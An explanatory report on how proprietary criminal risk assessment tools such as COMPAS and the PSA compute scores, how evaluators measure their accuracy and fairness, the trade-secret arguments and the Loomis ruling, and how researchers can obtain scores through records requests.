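# Evaluating proprietary criminal risk assessment tools when the model and data are withheld

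## How risk assessment tools work and who owns them

A criminal risk assessment tool is a fixed procedure that turns facts about a person into a score for the chance of a future event, usually a new arrest or a missed court date. Courts, jails, probation departments and parole boards across the United States use these scores, as do agencies in Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han et al., 2020) traces the practice to the early 1900s.

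Defendants often receive their first risk score soon after arrest, when a pretrial officer gives the judge who sets bail a score for the chance that the person will miss court or pick up a new charge. The judge then decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. After a conviction, the sentencing judge may see a score in the presentence report, a background file prepared by corrections staff. Probation departments use scores to decide how closely to supervise people, and parole boards consult them when deciding on release from prison. In Wisconsin, a single tool, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), informs decisions from arrest to final discharge, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS* page. Scores are probably used least at sentencing. Wang and colleagues say they are used most in bail, parole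 and social services, because American criminal law punishes people for past acts and forecasts therefore have little role at sentencing.

Some tools are open models, whose inputs, weights and cut-offs anyone can read. With closed tools, the company or agency withholds the formula, or the data an outsider would need to compute or test it. Owners of closed tools usually defend this as protecting a trade secret.

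### From facts to a risk band

Most tools draw their inputs, the facts that enter the score, from court records and a questionnaire that an official goes through with the person, according to a primer by the criminal justice news site The Appeal. A few, such as the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), use records alone. Developers divide inputs into static factors, such as criminal record, which cannot fall over time, and dynamic factors, such as drug use or employment, which can change. Someone whose score is based on static factors cannot lower it by finding work or finishing treatment.

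Northpointe, the firm that built COMPAS, argued in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) that risk scales should include dynamic factors so that an agency can track change. The guide acknowledges a rival view that criminal records are more objective, more reliable and quicker to collect, and it concedes that the firm's own risk scores generally come from static information. The line between static and dynamic factors is also blurry. The PSA uses only records, but a missed court date raises its score for new arrests for two years and then stops counting toward that score.

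Developers also disagree about which facts belong in a score. The PSA's score for violent re-arrest adds two points, out of a possible seven, if the person's current charge is violent. Northpointe left the current offense out of its violence scale, saying its research found the offense unimportant for predicting violent recidivism in general. Both choices may be right, since the PSA is used for defendants awaiting trial and Northpointe's scale is used mostly for people on probation.

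Each input then gets a weight, which determines how much it adds to or subtracts from the score. Developers estimate the weights from past cases with known outcomes, giving larger weights to inputs more strongly related to the outcome. The sum of the weighted inputs is the raw score.

A raw score means little by itself, so COMPAS converts it to a rank. Northpointe sorted the raw scores of a norm group, a reference population of people already assessed, from lowest to highest and divided the list into ten equal parts, or deciles. A person's reported score, from 1 to 10, is the decile their raw score falls into. A 4 therefore means that about 30% of the norm group scored lower and about 60% scored higher, not that the person has a 40% chance of the predicted outcome.

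The same person can receive a different score depending on the norm group. The guide lists eight groups for agencies to choose from: men and women separately, each split into prison and parole, jail, probation, and a composite of the three. Northpointe warned that if the norm group contains very violent people, a low decile does not necessarily indicate a low risk of violence. In 2016 the Wisconsin Department of Corrections replaced the company's national groups, which drew on New York, Virginia, Wyoming, Michigan, Massachusetts and California, with groups made up of its own assessments. A Wisconsin score of 6 from before the change therefore ranks a person against a different group than a 6 from after it.

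The last part of a tool is its cut-offs, the scores at which a person moves from one risk band to the next. On the COMPAS recidivism scales, 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. On the COMPAS substance abuse scale, the top band, "highly probable", begins at 5, so the same score can have different labels on different scales. Cut-offs can also differ by sex. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Cut Points Used for PATTERN v. 1.3*, which gives the published thresholds of the tool for federal prisoners, puts a man with 54 points on the general scale in the medium band and a woman with the same score in the high band.

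The results officials see also vary. COMPAS produces a bar chart of deciles. Kentucky requires results in words, so its version of the PSA reports levels such as low, moderate and high, according to a Stanford Law School (2019) fact sheet. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains that each jurisdiction must write a Release Conditions Matrix, a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release, before it starts using the tool. Two counties can therefore give the same defendant the same score but attach different conditions to it.

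### A score worked by hand

The PSA's formula is public, so anyone who knows the facts of a case can compute the result. It uses nine inputs to produce three scores: one for failure to appear in court, one for a new criminal arrest before trial (older documents call this New Criminal Activity, or NCA) and one for a new violent arrest. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) contains the full point tables. The table below shows the points for a new arrest, applied to a person aged 21 who has a pending charge, one prior misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date in the past two years.

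| Input | Answer that earns points | Points available | This person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | 22 or younger | 2 | 2 |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | 1 or 2; 3 or more | 1; 2 | 0 |
| Missed court date in past 2 years | 1; 2 or more | 1; 2 | 1 |
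| Prior sentence to incarceration | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 13 at most | 7 |

A second table converts the total to a score from 1 to 6. A total of 0 becomes a 1, 1–2 becomes a 2, 3–4 becomes a 3, 5–6 becomes a 4, 7–8 becomes a 5, and 9–13 becomes a 6. This person's 7 points become a 5.

The same facts produce the other two scores. For failure to appear, the pending charge adds 1, the conviction 1 and the recent missed court date 2, for a total of 4, which also converts to a 4. For violent arrest, assuming the current charge is not violent, the pending charge and the conviction add 1 each. The total of 2 is below the 4 needed to trigger the "violence flag", so the report shows no flag.

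Because every step is visible, a defense lawyer can also work out what would have changed the score. If the client had been 23, the total would be 5 and the score 4. If a clerk had listed a dismissed charge as pending, removing it would take off 3 points and lower the score to 3. The tool's rules help with this kind of check by requiring every report to show the person's result on each of the nine factors along with the three scores (Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, 2022). They also prohibit officials from scoring by hand, to avoid arithmetic errors.

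Even when the formula is open, the tables don't give an arrest rate for a score of 5, so someone has to follow a group of people who scored 5 and count how many are arrested. A proper test also requires scoring thousands of people, which takes local, state and national criminal history and court records that an outside evaluator may have no way to get.

### Where the same exercise stops for COMPAS

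Northpointe has published roughly the second half of the COMPAS calculation, so an outsider who knows a person's raw score and norm group can find the risk band. The 2012 guide gives the raw-score boundaries of each decile for a composite norm group of 7,381 people. On the general recidivism scale, a raw score above 0.00 and up to 0.20 falls in decile 7, which is medium, and one above 0.20 and up to 0.40 falls in decile 8, which is high.

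The guide contains no equation for the raw score. According to the guide, the general recidivism score uses 25 items, and its main inputs are prior criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. A reader cannot work out how much the pending charge or missed court date of the 21-year-old in the PSA example would add to the COMPAS raw score, or whether either would add anything.

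The violent recidivism scale looks better at first, because Northpointe did print a formula for it:

score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocation and education × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)

The letter w stands for five weights, and the guide does not give their values. It shows only whether each input raises or lowers the score. A higher age and a higher age at first arrest lower it, and the other three inputs raise it.

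The guide also walks through a hypothetical man, and his case shows how little the published material pins down. He is 51, his first arrest came at 33, his history of violence is in the top decile, and he lands in decile 3 for violent recidivism. Make him 25 with a first arrest at 16, Northpointe wrote, and he jumps to decile 8. If the published composite boundaries apply, that jump is a rise of somewhere between 1.0 and 1.5 in the raw score, from 26 fewer years of age and 17 fewer years at first arrest. A weight of 0.05 per year on age and zero on age at first arrest would produce it. So would 0.02 and 0.04, and so would any number of other pairs. (The example is not even consistent with itself: the man is "medium" on vocational and educational problems in one sentence and has none two sentences later.)

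Wang and colleagues reviewed the field in 2020 and also concluded that the full forms of the models are not available, although Northpointe's guidelines are public and researchers have run validation studies.

### The main tools and their owners

CSG Justice Center (2020), a policy organization that works with state governments, counted 19 instruments in broad use for predicting general offending and another 47 built for particular jurisdictions. A few appear repeatedly in court cases and research.

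COMPAS dates from 1998. Northpointe began in 1989 as a consulting and research firm, and Volaris Group later bought it, as Hill announced for the buyer in *Volaris Group Acquires Northpointe Institute for Public Management*. In January 2017, Northpointe and two sister companies took the single brand name equivant, according to equivant's *Let's Connect the Dots*. The ultimate owner is Constellation Software, which trades on the Toronto Stock Exchange; equivant's *About Us* page names it as the parent and says it holds its businesses forever. The old name still appears in legal documents. In California Courts' *Master Agreement MA-202002 Amendment Number 2*, dated October 15, 2025, the contractor is "Northpointe, Inc. d/b/a equivant", and the fee for its pretrial and case manager software is $1,500 per court user after a 15% discount. Anyone searching for contracts or filing a records request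 should try both names.

The firmest evidence of current COMPAS use is from Wisconsin, where the Department of Corrections was still assessing people with it at prison intake in fiscal year 2025. Wang and colleagues also listed Florida, Michigan, Wyoming and New Mexico in 2020, but those agencies may have changed tools since. The product changes as well. A Stanford Law School (2019) fact sheet quotes the company's plan to replace its pretrial scale in California with a new one, CAPA, built on data from a California jurisdiction. The name "COMPAS" may therefore refer to different formulas in a 2014 data set and a 2026 contract.

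The Canadian psychologists Don Andrews and James Bonta developed the Level of Service tools, with Stephen Wormith joining them on the later version, and Multi-Health Systems (MHS) publishes them. MHS still lists the older tool, the 54-item LSI-R, but advises customers to buy its successor, the LS/CMI. The LS/CMI condenses those items to 43, and its score covers eight areas, including criminal history, companions and leisure, according to MHS's *LS/CMI* (2024) brochure. An assessor needs an interview of 20 to 30 minutes. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Level of Service / Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)* profile classes the tool as proprietary and prices a kit for 25 assessments at $400, or $16 a person. The University of Cincinnati Corrections Institute (UCCI) teaches the tool but tells agencies that they must keep buying forms from MHS because UCCI does not own the copyright.

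Georgia's accountability courts switched from the LSI-R to the LS/CMI in October 2019, according to the Council of Accountability Court Judges' *LS/CMI Risk Assessment* page. Researchers are still testing the newer tool. MHS's list of studies by jurisdiction includes a 2026 study on cultural bias among Indigenous and non-Indigenous men in Quebec's correctional system.

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy that now operates as Arnold Ventures, developed the PSA from 1.5 million cases in about 300 jurisdictions. The weights in its *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) are the same as those in the 2020 tables. Anyone may read the formula, but the foundation kept the copyright, and users must accept its terms. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research handles training and support. Its *Implementing the PSA* lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users, along with individual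 counties, most recently El Dorado County, California, which joined in 2026.

Several states have built their own risk assessment tools. Ohio has the Ohio Risk Assessment System (ORAS), a family of tools for different stages of a case, and Virginia has the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI). The Ohio Criminal Sentencing Commission has collected 2019 fact sheets on both with the COMPAS guide, which is a convenient starting point for comparing them. State ownership can make a formula easier to obtain, because the agency that holds it is subject to public records law, but it does not by itself make the case data available.

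### What evaluators measure

Recidivism, the outcome that most of these tools predict, has no single definition. Suppose that 100 people leave jail and that, within two years, police arrest 40 of them, courts convict 25 and 10 go to prison. The recidivism rate is 40%, 25% or 10%, depending on whether it counts arrests, convictions or imprisonment. Northpointe built its general scale to predict a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years of the assessment. The PSA counts any arrest before trial, including one by citation or summons. Wang and colleagues counted only new charges that ended in conviction. Even one table can mix definitions. In Northpointe's summary of its accuracy studies, two sets of Michigan figures are in columns headed "arrest", although those studies used convictions, according to a footnote.

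The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. For example, if a tool gives ten people the scores 1 to 10, one each, and the four people with scores of 3, 6, 8 and 10 reoffend over the next two years, the base rate is 40%.

AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores rank people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If four people reoffended and six did not, there are 24 pairs to compare. Among those who reoffended, the person with a 10 outscores all six others, the 8 outscores five, the 6 outscores four and the 3 outscores two. The ranking is right in 17 of the 24 pairs, so the AUC is 0.71.

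New York's criminal justice agency, DCJS, reported that same figure for COMPAS among people on probation, and Northpointe's guide describes values from 0.70 to 0.75 as moderate to strong. The results in practice are less impressive than that description suggests. In the New York study, rearrest rates rose from 16.9% in the low band to 32.7% in the medium band and 53.8% in the high band, but 46% of the people labeled "high risk" had no new arrest.

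AUC depends only on how a tool ranks people, so a tool can have a high AUC while overstating the risk of an entire group. Checking calibration reveals this error. A tool is calibrated across groups when people with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of group. If 100 men and 50 women score 7, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women reoffend, the rate is 40% for both and a score of 7 is calibrated by sex. If only 10 of the women reoffend, a 7 corresponds to a 40% rate for men and a 20% rate for women, and a judge who reads it the same way for both will treat the women as riskier than they are.

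The two error rates depend on the score threshold for "high risk". The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool rated high risk, and the false negative rate is the share of people who reoffended whom the tool rated low risk. If scores of 5 or more count as high risk for the ten people in the example, three of the six who did not reoffend (scores 5, 7 and 9) are rated high risk, a false positive rate of 50%, and one of the four who reoffended (score 3) is rated low risk, a false negative rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 8 lowers the false positive rate to one in six (17%) and raises the false negative rate to two in four (50%). The AUC is the same at both thresholds because the people and their scores have not changed.

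The best-known criticism of COMPAS is based on these rates. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly rated black defendants a higher risk for violent recidivism twice as often as white defendants. It also reported that white defendants who went on to commit violent offenses were 63% more likely than black defendants who did so to have been rated low risk. Because COMPAS has three risk bands, the cutoff for an error rate can fall between scores of 4 and 5 or between 7 and 8, and the rate cannot be interpreted unless its author states which cutoff applies.

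## Finding out what is withheld and on what grounds

ProPublica computed error rates for COMPAS without seeing its formula. That test needs only defendants' scores and records of who was arrested again, and its reporters had both for Broward County. They could not have used the same data to explain why a defendant received a particular score. When a company or agency responds to a request by saying that a tool is proprietary, the evaluator therefore still has to find out which parts it is withholding.

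### The layers of a tool

The scoring procedure has six layers. The questionnaire is the set of questions an official asks. The list of inputs names the answers and records that enter the score, which may be a small share of the questionnaire. Transformations change an input before the weight applies. For example, the PSA records only whether a person is 22 or younger, so a man of 23 and a man of 60 get the same points for age. The weights, the norm group and the cut-offs follow.

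The seventh layer is the version of the software an agency was running on the day it produced a score. The other three are data: the cases the developer used to build the tool, the scores of individual people, and the outcomes, such as arrests, that show whether the scores were right.

In the table, "partly" means that some of the layer is public or that the owner sells it, and "withheld" means that an outsider cannot simply look it up.

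| Layer | COMPAS | LS/CMI | ORAS | PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Partly | Partly: sold to customers | Partly | None: records only |
| List of inputs | Partly | Partly: areas public, items sold | Published | Published |
| Transformations | Withheld | Partly: sold | Published | Published |
| Weights | Withheld | Partly: sold | Published | Published |
| Norm group | Partly | Partly: sold | None: points convert directly | None: points convert directly |
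| Cut-offs | Published, but agencies can vary them | Partly: sold | Published | Published |
| Software version | Partly | Partly: edition named | Partly | Published |
| Development data | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Individual scores | Withheld, except Broward County | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld; Kentucky on request |
| Outcomes | Partly: court records | Partly: court records | Partly: court records | Partly: court records |

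The LS/CMI column is unusual because the scoring method is known (an assessor adds up the items that apply), but MHS sells the forms and the manual. ORAS is more open because the University of Cincinnati researchers who built it published its items, points and cut-offs in a 2009 report. In the bottom three rows, the PSA is little more open than COMPAS. The PSA's owner has described the cases used to develop it, but the description doesn't provide the data itself, and courts and pretrial agencies hold the scores of individual defendants.

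Several of the COMPAS entries need explaining, starting with transformations. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* describes both recidivism scales as linear equations and prints the violence formula with age multiplied by a single weight, which suggests that each extra year lowers the score by the same amount. Wang and colleagues report, from an earlier analysis of the Broward scores, that COMPAS does not seem to depend linearly on age. Both can be true if Northpointe applies a nonlinear transformation to age before weighting it, because the equation would still be linear in the transformed age. An evaluator who takes the printed formula literally could therefore misjudge how age affects the score.

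The agency should be able to say which norm group it uses, because a company FAQ, Northpointe (2012), describes the norm group as a choice made when the system is set up. The guide prints the boundaries between deciles for one composite group, but the software's default is a composite of the person's own sex, so a decile that an outsider works out from the printed table may not match the one on the report.

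According to the guide, the software changes, and each agency can switch scales on and off, which renumbers the questions. Cut-offs can also vary across jurisdictions, according to Severson (2026), *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*. The evaluator should get the version, the norm group and the cut-offs in writing, with the dates each applied.

Even a partial description of the development data can reveal possible flaws in a tool. Northpointe built its pretrial scale on felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan. According to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), the records could miss felonies that defendants in the unsupervised group committed outside the county. A reviewer who knows this can ask whether the scale underestimates the risk posed by unsupervised people. The model's weights alone would not reveal this gap in the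 records.

### Six inputs or 137

The number of inputs COMPAS uses is disputed. A January 2018 article in *Science Advances* put it at 137. The company that makes COMPAS, equivant, called this a serious error in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. It said that most of the 137 items measure needs, such as housing or job problems, which help staff plan treatment, and that the risk assessment "has six inputs only".

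The company appears to be right on the main point, that its risk scores use only part of the 137-item questionnaire. Its 2012 guide counts 25 items behind the general recidivism score and 28 behind the violence score, about a fifth of the questionnaire in each case. Wang and colleagues also refer to a subset of the 137. Severson's 2026 study still describes COMPAS as combining information from 137 questions to produce its risk classifications, though a few lines later it correctly gives the violence scale five inputs.

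The company probably counts a whole scale as one input, which would explain how six inputs can be 25 items. The violence formula has five inputs, and three of them are scales with 25 questions in total: history of violence (9), history of noncompliance (5), and vocation and education (11). Current age and age at first arrest make 27, one short of the 28 in the guide, and nothing in the guide accounts for the missing item. Less is public about the general recidivism score. The guide lists four themes and the reply to *Science Advances* gives the number of inputs as six, but neither matches the themes to the inputs. The reply also refers to "the COMPAS risk assessment" as though there were only one, although the company's formula for the violence scale has five inputs rather than six.

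Anyone checking a report for mistakes needs to know which answers count toward a score and by how much. Suppose an official wrongly records that most of a defendant's friends have been arrested. The defendant can expect the error to affect his general recidivism score, because criminal associates are one of its four themes, but he cannot tell whether that question is one of the 25 used or how much a correction would change his score. If the error concerns his schooling, he knows that it affects his violence score, but not by how much.

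The company also maintains more broadly that it already explains the tool. Besides the guide, Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) goes through the scales one by one, and the state of Michigan keeps a copy online. A CUNY teaching unit, *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars*, lists a 2024 company paper titled "Debunking Misconceptions About the COMPAS Core Instrument". These documents are a fair reply to critics who treat COMPAS as a complete unknown, but they omit the weights and the full item list for general recidivism.

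The company now sells a revised version, the COMPAS-R Core. *Behind-the-Scenes*, equivant's account of the redesign, reports that customers asked for a tool in which the weight of each item is "clear and easy to explain" and calls the result transparent, but it doesn't include the weights. Agencies that bought the new version may well have the weights, so it is worth asking an agency which version it uses before assuming that the formula is unavailable.

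### When the formula is public and the answers are not

A tool can also be closed to outsiders even when its formula is public. Wang and colleagues ran into this when they tried to compare their own models with the tools courts use. They examined 14 tools and could include only two, the PSA and COMPAS.

The researchers write in an appendix that the formulas for most of the other tools are public but require facts that they did not have. Their data, from criminal records in Broward County and Kentucky, contained criminal history and age. The table below rearranges their comparison to show what else each tool needs.

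| Tool | Inputs beyond criminal history and age |
|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment (PSA) | None |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Other |
| Salient Factor score | Alcohol and drugs |
| Statistical Information on Recidivism Score (Canada) | Education or work; other |
| Ohio Risk Assessment System (ORAS) | Housing; education or work; alcohol and drugs |
| Colorado Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool | Housing; mental health; alcohol and drugs; other |
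| Connecticut pretrial tool | Education or work; peers or family; mental health; alcohol and drugs |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) | Housing; education or work; alcohol and drugs; other |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide | Peers or family; mental health; alcohol and drugs; other |
| LS/CMI | Money; education or work; peers or family; alcohol and drugs; other |
| Federal Pretrial Risk Assessment | Money; housing; education or work; peers or family; alcohol and drugs; other |
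| Service Planning Instrument | Education or work; peers or family; mental health; alcohol and drugs; other |
| Vera Point Scale | Education or work; peers or family; mental health; alcohol and drugs; other |
| COMPAS | Education or work; peers or family; mental health; alcohol and drugs; other |

Eleven of the 14 tools use alcohol or drug problems and nine use education or work. Court records rarely contain either, so an interviewer usually has to ask. Karp (2023), in *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*, found that several widely used tools also score a defendant's abstract beliefs, friendships and family relationships. She worked from the questionnaires, scoresheets and reports themselves, so a determined outsider can collect the blank forms, but no research team could expect to download thousands of people's answers about their friends and drug use.

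The COMPAS row may be wrong, because it marks mental health, which appears neither in the published violence formula nor among the themes of the general score. If the row describes the whole questionnaire instead, it should also mark money and housing, for which COMPAS has separate scales. That four careful researchers produced a row that doesn't match the company's guide suggests the guide is hard to use.

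Wang and colleagues could test COMPAS scores without computing them because ProPublica had obtained the Broward scores under Florida's open-records law and made them public. The PSA was the only tool on the list that they could compute from records, and they could do so for only 1,954 of the 11,757 people in Broward with COMPAS scores, or about one in six. In Kentucky the PSA scores came with the data. Officials there had used criminal records from inside and outside the state, but the researchers received only Kentucky records, so they could not have rebuilt every input.

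The right request depends on what is withheld. If the formula is secret, only the company can supply the weights, but an evaluator can still ask the agency for scores and compare them with outcomes. If the evaluator has the formula but not the item-level answers, asking the company will not help. The evaluator needs either the answers or the scores, and the agency holds both. It is more likely to refuse because of privacy than trade secrecy. An agency that will not release answers about drug use may release total scores with the names removed.

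For COMPAS, neither the weights nor all of the input data are public. Even if equivant published every weight, a researcher could not recompute the Broward violence scores, because the public data do not include the answers to the 11 questions about school and work.

### Why companies keep the formula

A company that charges for each user or each assessment has a commercial reason to withhold its formula, because anyone with the weights and the questionnaire could build a spreadsheet that does the same job. Copyright would give the company little help, since it protects the wording of a form and not the method of calculation. A foundation that wants courts to adopt its tool loses nothing by publishing the points.

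LS/CMI scores are easy to add up, so MHS makes its money from the copyrighted forms. COMPAS, equivant's tool, runs as web software. An official types in answers and gets back a bar chart, so the agency can use COMPAS without having the weights.

Developers' trade secret claims hide the workings of these tools from the public and often from the agencies that use them, according to *Layered Opacity* (Winters, 2021). For example, the Bernalillo County jail in New Mexico commissioned Severson's study and supplied records of more than 40,000 bookings. Severson nevertheless reported that the weights remain proprietary, and he tested the jail's security classifications without being able to trace how any answer contributed to them.

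A licence can also forbid an agency to share manuals, screens or technical documents, and a cautious official may read that clause as covering the scores too. It helps to request the contract early, because its confidentiality clause shows what the agency promised to protect, which is often less than the agency believes.

### Does a risk formula qualify as a trade secret?

Most states base their definition of a trade secret on a model law, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 applies nearly the same test. The information can be a formula, a computer program or a compilation of data. It must have economic value because competitors do not know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means, and the owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Proper means include independent invention and, generally, reverse engineering. A rival who rebuilds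 a formula from lawfully obtained scores has therefore generally not stolen it, though a contract may forbid the attempt.

The COMPAS weights probably qualify as a trade secret. Northpointe left them out of its guide, and its software returns results without showing the calculation, which looks like a reasonable effort at secrecy. Selling the tool to governments does not by itself end the secrecy if the buyers either never receive the formula or promise to keep it confidential.

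Economic value is the more debatable element. Wang and colleagues argue that many open tools are as accurate as COMPAS, and one study of parolees found that four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted arrest as well as COMPAS did. If so, a competitor would gain little predictive power from the weights. However, the law requires only some actual or potential value, and a court would probably accept that a rival could profit by offering agencies the scores they are used to at a lower price.

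The trade secret claim is weaker for the other layers. Northpointe's guide lists the inputs to the violence score, the decile boundaries and the cut-offs, so these are no longer secret. The claim is weaker still for individual scores, because public officials produce them about people in their own custody and one person's decile reveals almost nothing about the formula. The company's best argument would be that releasing thousands of scores with their inputs could help a rival reconstruct the weights. That argument supports limiting what is released with the scores, but it doesn't apply to releasing only scores and outcomes.

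When an agency replies "trade secret" to a request for everything, that reason usually covers only one or two layers out of ten. A judge or legislature can still order disclosure of those layers even if they are genuine trade secrets, often on condition that the recipients keep them confidential.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known legal challenge to a closed tool came from Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting in La Crosse County. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. His presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk for pretrial, general and violent recidivism. The Department of Corrections warned in the report that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether a person goes to prison.

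The prosecutor urged the judge to use the scores anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk tools. He said the tools suggested "you're extremely high risk to re-offend". He imposed consecutive terms of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years to be served in confinement.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that using COMPAS violated due process in three ways: its secrecy kept him from checking that the information was accurate, he was judged by group data rather than as an individual, and the tool took his sex into account. A defense expert, David Thompson, testified that a sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing the defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

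The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in July 2016, with no dissents. Writing for the court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Bradley (2016) accepted that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information. Loomis relied on two precedents. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report the defense never saw in full, and in *State v. Skaff* (1989), a Wisconsin judge had refused to let the defendant read his presentence report. Bradley found the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same COMPAS report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers, mostly about his record, such as 12 prior arrests, and he could correct any that were wrong. He could also argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

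This reasoning treats access to some of the inputs as a substitute for access to the weights. Loomis could check whether he had 12 arrests, but not whether 12 arrests should have given him a score of 8 or 6. The list of 21 answers was also incomplete, since the two recidivism scores use 25 or 28 items according to Northpointe's 2012 guide. Bradley's point that the judge and defendant saw the same page fairly distinguishes the case from *Gardner*, where the judge knew something that the defense did not. But neither of them knew how the score was calculated, and it is hard to see why that should make it more reliable.

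The dispute over sex shows the problem with secrecy most clearly. Loomis said COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. The state said the tool scored men and women alike and then ranked each person against a norm group of the same sex. Northpointe's guide supports the state on the ranking, and the published violence formula has no input for sex. Without the full formulas, nobody could rule out that sex also entered a raw score. The court decided that the question did not matter because using sex made the predictions more accurate, and noted that Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim.

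The trial judge's account decided the case. At a later hearing he said that he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his view and would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not be contesting the sentence if it had contained no reference to COMPAS. Nobody can verify a judge's statement about what he would have done, and the trial judge had listed the risk tools among his reasons at the original hearing. The Supreme Court accepted his statement and found that the score had carried little or no weight.

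The court also restricted how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must also warn the judge that:

- the company has invoked the tool's proprietary nature to prevent disclosure of how it weighs factors and determines scores;
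- the scores rest on group data and identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a cross-validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and re-norming;
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions and not for sentencing.

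The warnings give a judge no guidance on how much caution to use. A judge who learns that the weights are secret still cannot tell whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or ignore it. One warning is also out of date, because the Department of Corrections replaced the national norm groups with Wisconsin ones in 2016. Bradley had said that the list of warnings should change as new information came in. The new norm groups do not replace the missing validation study, because they show how a person ranks among Wisconsin offenders but not whether those who rank high reoffend more often.

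Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and had got few answers. She objected that the court, which "needed all the help it could get," had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, and had given no reason.

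The headline of equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* states that the court affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing, but the text also quotes the condition that judges observe the ruling's limitations. The court did not decide whether COMPAS may be used for bail, supervision or parole, because Loomis did not challenge those uses. It noted that Northpointe considers COMPAS a trade secret but did not examine whether it legally qualifies as one.

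Loomis appealed to the United States Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case in 2017 (Wikipedia, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*). That refusal is not a ruling on the merits, so the Wisconsin decision binds only Wisconsin courts. Bradley had written that a score that determined a sentence would raise due process problems. Neither court had to decide whether a defendant sentenced that way could demand to see the weights.

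## Getting the scores, the data or the model

To measure how well a tool predicts, an evaluator needs scores and outcomes, which a public records request to the agency that uses the tool may produce. A research agreement usually also provides the criminal history behind each score. The model's weights are harder to get, but in *Flores v. Stanford*, a New York parole case, a judge ordered Northpointe to disclose the COMPAS formulas to a short list of people who had to keep them secret. Legislators or agencies could make such access routine by requiring it in statutes or purchasing contracts.

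### Public records requests

ProPublica got its COMPAS scores through a public records request to the Broward County Sheriff's Office. Florida's open-records law covers nearly every record that a state or local agency holds unless the legislature has exempted it, and this included the scores in the sheriff's database. The office released scores from 2013 and 2014 for 18,610 people, and ProPublica kept the 11,757 whom officials had assessed before trial. The release included names and dates of birth, which let the reporters look up each person's later arrests, but not the model's weights or defendants' answers to the questionnaire.

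Officials generally have to copy records they already hold but do not have to create new ones, so a request should name existing fields. For COMPAS these are the person's name and date of birth, the date of the assessment and the reason for it, the scale, the raw score, the decile and the software version. Agencies label the fields differently, so a short first request for the contract, the user manual and the list of database fields will show what to ask for. The follow-up period must also have passed before the scores can be evaluated, so with a two-year follow-up, a score from December 2026 can't be used until December 2028.

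The same request can fail where the law exempts the records. Idaho's Public Records Act exempts trade secrets and defines them to include formulas and computer programs, according to PEER's *State Public Records Law*, a guide from an advocacy group for public employees. An agency could withhold the COMPAS weights on that basis if it had them. A list of scores is neither a formula nor a program, so a requester refused on this ground could ask the agency to explain in writing how the exemption covers scores.

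Exemptions for personal records are harder to get around. Wisconsin, for example, makes presentence reports confidential after sentencing, so the public cannot see the COMPAS scores in them, although it could see scores from a Florida jail. Removing the names addresses the privacy concern but leaves the evaluator unable to find later arrests. The agency would have to add each person's later arrests before removing the names, and records laws seldom require officials to do this.

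### Research agreements

An agency may do the matching voluntarily. Wang and colleagues obtained their Kentucky data through a special request to the research office of the state's court system. The data covered pretrial interviews from July 2009 to June 2018, joined to court records of charges and case results. Other researchers can apply to the same office, but they cannot download the file as they can with the Broward data.

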